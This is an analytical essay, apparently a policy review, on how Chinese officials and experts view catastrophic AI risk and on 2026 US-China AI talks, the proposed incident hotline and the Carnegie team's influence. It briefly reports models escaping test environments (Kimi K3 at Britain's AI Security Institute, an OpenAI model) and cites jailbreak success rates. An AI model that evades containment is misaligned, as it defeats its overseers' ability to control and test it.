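The fourth study examines a case in which caution would have a visible downside. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some commentators concluded that China had refused to cooperate on safety at all.

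Sheehan and Zhuang think the officials were mainly reacting to what Amodei had written about China. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian governments allowed, and he named the Chinese Communist Party as the chief concern. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media reported this, but the government made no statement. Its silence then supports Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation, though the ministry's comment on Amodei answered a question, and perhaps nobody had asked about the earlier statements.

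The state press treated the danger itself more mildly. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw both American positions, slowing down and racing ahead, as attempts to contain China. Yet *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the same newspaper two days earlier, accepted that the risks of AI were real and shared. The ministry rejected an American's warning as "fearmongering" on September 14, the same day that other officials published their own warning in version 3.0 of the safety framework.

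Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism but not outright rejection. Much of the coverage in China's business and technology press only reported what American executives had said. Many skeptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. They stress that the community is "in no way embracing pacing", and their evidence of interest in it comes from private conversations.

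In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet from such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for a slowdown. But on December 2, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that other senior advisers there also rejected a slowdown.

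Gao's remarks are awkward for the team because he was Sheehan's first example of a worried scientist, and he now publicly rejects a policy that Sheehan and Zhuang had found only skepticism about. He may still believe what he wrote in 2021, since he also argued that regulation should make AI trustworthy. But his case shows that a Chinese scientist's concern about AGI does not reliably predict which policies he will support.

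### The case for doubt

Channing Lee offers a rival interpretation in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. She argues that the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed, rather than safety versus speed as in America. In her view, party leaders worry first that AI will weaken their command of information and social order. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He recommended stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing anything down.

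Lee adds that the agencies with power have other priorities. The economic planners and the industry ministry are carrying out "AI+", a plan to raise use of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The experts who worry about frontier risks have far less authority. Chinese developers have more to fear from a politically sensitive answer than from a dangerous capability that may never appear. Lee grants that the CAC's framework covers loss of control, but she asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

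The companies' own pledges are open to a similar doubt. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI firms signed safety commitments, which Singer cited as a sign of common ground with Western developers. China Media Project points out that ten of them also helped prepare CAC standards issued three months later. The standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." Firms have to test for these risks before they can release a model, though this doesn't show that they ignore catastrophic risk.

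Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, attribute China's talk of AI governance to its ambitions abroad. They describe a series of international proposals since 2023 that win Beijing goodwill in developing countries. They argue that the spread of Chinese standards would also make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American firms to compete.

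Sheehan and Singer had already addressed the diplomatic explanation in writing about version 2.0 of the framework. They conceded that it came with an official English translation and that its drafters linked the first version to Xi's global initiative. But they pointed out that the first version had led to domestic standards. Officials also released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and at the UN they presented a different proposal about spreading the use of AI. This is a good answer for the framework but not for CnAISDA, where the team's own finding is close to Wong's.

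The team concedes most of Lee's case on priorities. Sheehan and Singer write that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They differ from Lee mainly in emphasis, and both views can be right. The team focuses on how far official concern has moved since 2021, when it barely existed, while Lee focuses on how it ranks against other goals today.

Leaders might also believe in the danger and still feel little urgency. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes officials as confident that the state could shut AI systems down, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. A leader who trusts those measures could sincerely endorse human control and still see no need for new limits on developers.

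### What would count as proof

More speeches would add little evidence that Chinese leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously, since Xi already says that AI must stay under human control and any government can say so without giving anything up. Action that requires a sacrifice would be more convincing. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, uses this standard to argue that Beijing truly believes in climate change. He writes that energy security alone could explain China's solar panels and electric cars, but not its effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance.

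For AI, the equivalent would be a binding duty to test whether frontier models could help with weapons or escape human control, backed by the power to delay the release of models that fail. A state testing body with its own staff and budget would also count, as would a decision to hold back a leading Chinese model for reasons unrelated to politics. If the binding standards still cover only content, labels and ordinary security after several more years of revisions to the framework, the doubters will have the stronger case. Silence alone would be weaker evidence, because officials could be acting in private. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to SCSP.

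In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. If Chinese regulators made Moonshot fix the problem before releasing a more capable model, that would be evidence that they take loss-of-control risk seriously, because they would be accepting a delay to a national champion.

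## Advice to Western governments and its influence

The Carnegie team believes Chinese leaders worry about extreme AI risks but put growth first. A government with these priorities is unlikely to accept strict limits on its AI industry, though it might exchange information on how to test dangerous models. The team recommends little more than this kind of exchange. Sheehan and Singer address their advice mostly to Washington because American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems.

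### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026, two months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He assumes that each country will reduce AI risk only because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. He thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic.

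Talks can still make both countries better at building AI safely. Even leading scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Sheehan therefore cares more about each government improving its own measures than about both adopting the same ones. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator's control. Chinese officials know more about running a system of mandatory registration, testing and technical standards. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from that system without copying the parts that conflict with free speech.

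Talks also let each side see what the other is doing. Without this information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win, and they may feel pressure to do the same. Sheehan expects better information to ease this pressure, but it could also increase the pressure if American officials learned that Chinese developers did very little testing.

Technical talks don't require Americans to trust Chinese officials. Americans can't simply believe officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that they can often tell from a long technical discussion whether the Chinese side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. He calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. He admits that understanding does not guarantee action, and wants officials to combine what they learn with an analysis of the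 other side's interests.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, suggests that US-China talks on AI include experts from outside government, such as members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. They would raise the technical level of the talks. But they are also among the Chinese experts most worried about extreme risks, so Americans who dealt mainly with them might overestimate how much Beijing as a whole shares that worry.

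### What can safely be shared

Learning how to test for a dangerous ability sometimes means learning how to create it. Sheehan proposes sharing only what helps safety much more than capability. For example, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He says officials must monitor this balance closely, but does not explain how they would measure it.

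Some aspects of safety are measurable. Knight and Singer cite US government tests of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. If a technique cut both rates by a quarter, to 70.5 and 6 percent, both groups of models would be "25 percent safer", but the technique would prevent 23.5 harmful responses per hundred attempts on DeepSeek's models and only 2 on the American ones. An attacker who could try twice would still get a harmful response from the improved DeepSeek models about nine times in ten, if the attempts were independent.

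Capability is just as hard to reduce to one number. An average gain of 2 percent could include a large gain in a single dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. Safety and capability scores also tend to rise together. Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing* and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. Other side effects take years to appear. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Sheehan's percentages are therefore a useful illustration of the principle, but officials could not apply them as a test.

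Knight and Singer propose a more practical rule, that the two countries share how to run safety tests but not what the tests contain. Their example is a secure laboratory study that measures whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than the published literature would. The countries could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for dangerous substances, but would not reveal how their experts get a model to help or the biological knowledge involved. They could also compare content filters and limits on use, which work from outside the model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

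The rule is easier to follow than a ratio, but it could make safety tests less reliable. Test results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, so a country that learned the procedure but not the best prompting methods might pass a dangerous model as safe. Sheehan accepts a similar tradeoff when he says talks could move to broader approaches if technical exchanges prove too risky.

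Both sides also need something to contribute to the talks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of frontier risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his own company's. Singer treats this as a reason to expect more from talks now than in 2024. He also wants the US government to consult frontier developers about what it can safely disclose, while bearing in mind that they have their own interests.

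### Chips and more ambitious proposals

The Carnegie scholars want to keep export controls out of the talks. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Beijing wants those controls lifted. The Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in May 2024, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who, in Singer's account, were motivated by that goal. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal in which Washington would loosen controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

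Sheehan argues against such a deal because safety takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and a government that acts only as a concession will not make that effort. He writes that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain. Refusing to bargain would keep the talks from becoming another trade negotiation, but it would also leave Washington with little to offer if Beijing's interest in safety turned out to be weak.

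Others want the talks to achieve more. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe two such proposals and argue against them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He agrees with the Carnegie scholars that chip controls should stay out of the talks, and would tighten those controls to preserve America's lead. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft.

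McGuire and Sheehan disagree about how much each country will do out of self-interest. A government has reason to stop a model from helping terrorists, whose victims could be its own citizens. It has less reason to delay a powerful model if its rival will release one anyway. Each side might then accept a limit only if the other did too, and acting in parallel would not produce that limit. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. He sees it as a starting point and binding agreements as a bonus.

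The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made a more demanding proposal in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged officials to discuss a deliberate slowdown when they met in September. Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in TIME that month that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to discuss (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026).

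*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains some of the obstacles. Companies would have to agree on what counts as slower development, somebody would have to check that they complied, and governments would then have to support the arrangement and extend it abroad. Singer supports investment in verification tools but describes the science behind them as nascent. He also thinks Beijing's opposition may soften if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Pacing and parallel action are therefore compatible, and better testing would help with both.

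### What the 2026 summits produced

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

That dialogue took place in September, four months later. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was held during the eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the commerce ministry's Chinese statement.

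Carnegie's Knight and Singer had recommended narrow talks between technical experts, insulated from the rest of the US-China relationship. Instead, senior economic officials led both delegations in September. They matched in rank and had the authority to make commitments, but they were also negotiating tariffs, so a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

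Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement. Days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected any global scheme to control AI.

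Prescott (2026), who works in another Carnegie program, harshly criticized this outcome in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. He contrasted the state dinner for Xi with a week of alarming reports from AI companies. OpenAI, for example, had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This resembles a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi about the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the 2024 statement as a model for parallel action, because each country already had its own reasons for the policy and the two negotiated only the announcement.

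Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The leaders still met and reached their understanding on military AI. This is modest evidence for the Carnegie scholars' hope that the two governments can discuss AI risks without settling their dispute over chips.

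It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. A Caixin column on November 24 still carried a note that the round was scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a meeting since. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The hotline

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Lucy Luo of the Carnegie team proposed in September 2026 in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*. Luo argues that a hotline should fix the shortcomings of earlier crisis lines and adapt to the demands of frontier AI.

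Those shortcomings are serious. ChinaTalk recounts that when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as climate talks, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A government that treats communication as a favor may cut it off after an accident, when it would be most useful.

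An AI incident poses difficulties that a missile launch does not. Engineers may need days to work out what a model did and whether someone directed it, and a developer may know about a problem long before its government does. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on which events warrant a warning and how companies should pass on the facts.

They have published no such rules. Prescott wrote that the channel might amount to Bessent and China's vice premier agreeing to answer each other's calls. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no one had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

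### Evidence of influence

Carnegie's clearest influence on policy was in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, was one of the group's three leaders. Singer and Stanford's Rishi Bommasani led the writing of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The report recommended more transparency from developers, third-party assessment of models, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

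The next month State Senator Scott Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and said he was acting on the group's recommendations. His amendments required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. When Newsom signed the law in September 2025, he called it responsive to the report. Wiener's bill had included whistleblower protections before the report came out, and legislators did not adopt everything in the report. The law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any.

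This evidence is strong because the politicians responsible named the report as a source. But Singer was one of many contributors, and the report draws its lessons from cases such as tobacco and the early internet. The evidence shows that a member of the team has helped to shape an important AI law, but not that officials act on the team's research about China.

The Brookings commentary is the best evidence that other analysts have taken up Carnegie's advice on China. MacCarthy and Schonander credit Sheehan with the "parallel" framework, build their own proposal around it and endorse Knight and Singer's suggestions for the agenda. Their commentary appeared on July 14, nine days before Sheehan's essay, so they must have come across the idea in something he said or wrote earlier. They also go further than he does by ruling out a binding treaty or even shared norms as goals, whereas he would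 welcome binding agreements if they became possible.

Citations are weaker evidence of influence. Before the May summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cited Knight and Singer among several advocates of cooperation, including the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Prescott links to Sheehan's essay, but the two are colleagues. A citation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, or a place on a course reading list shows that people read the work, but not that a government changed course.

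Some official policy now resembles the team's advice. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Knight and Singer had recommended something similar in an April essay. But other events could explain the change. The day after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point for official talks. Singer's own article came out the day before the Beijing summit, when AI was already on the agenda.

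The same caution applies to chips and the hotline. Singer notes that American officials had already rejected trading chips for safety in 2024, so his 2026 advice supported an existing position. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed an AI hotline with China in October 2026, shortly after Luo did, but IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that she modeled it on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. Anyone looking for a way to manage accidents between rival powers might have thought of that precedent.

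An official crediting the team's advice for a decision, or a legislator relying on testimony from one of its members, would be better evidence of influence. Some influence may leave no public record. Participants in the Track 2 dialogues that Singer convenes, for example, could take an idea back to their governments without saying where they heard it.
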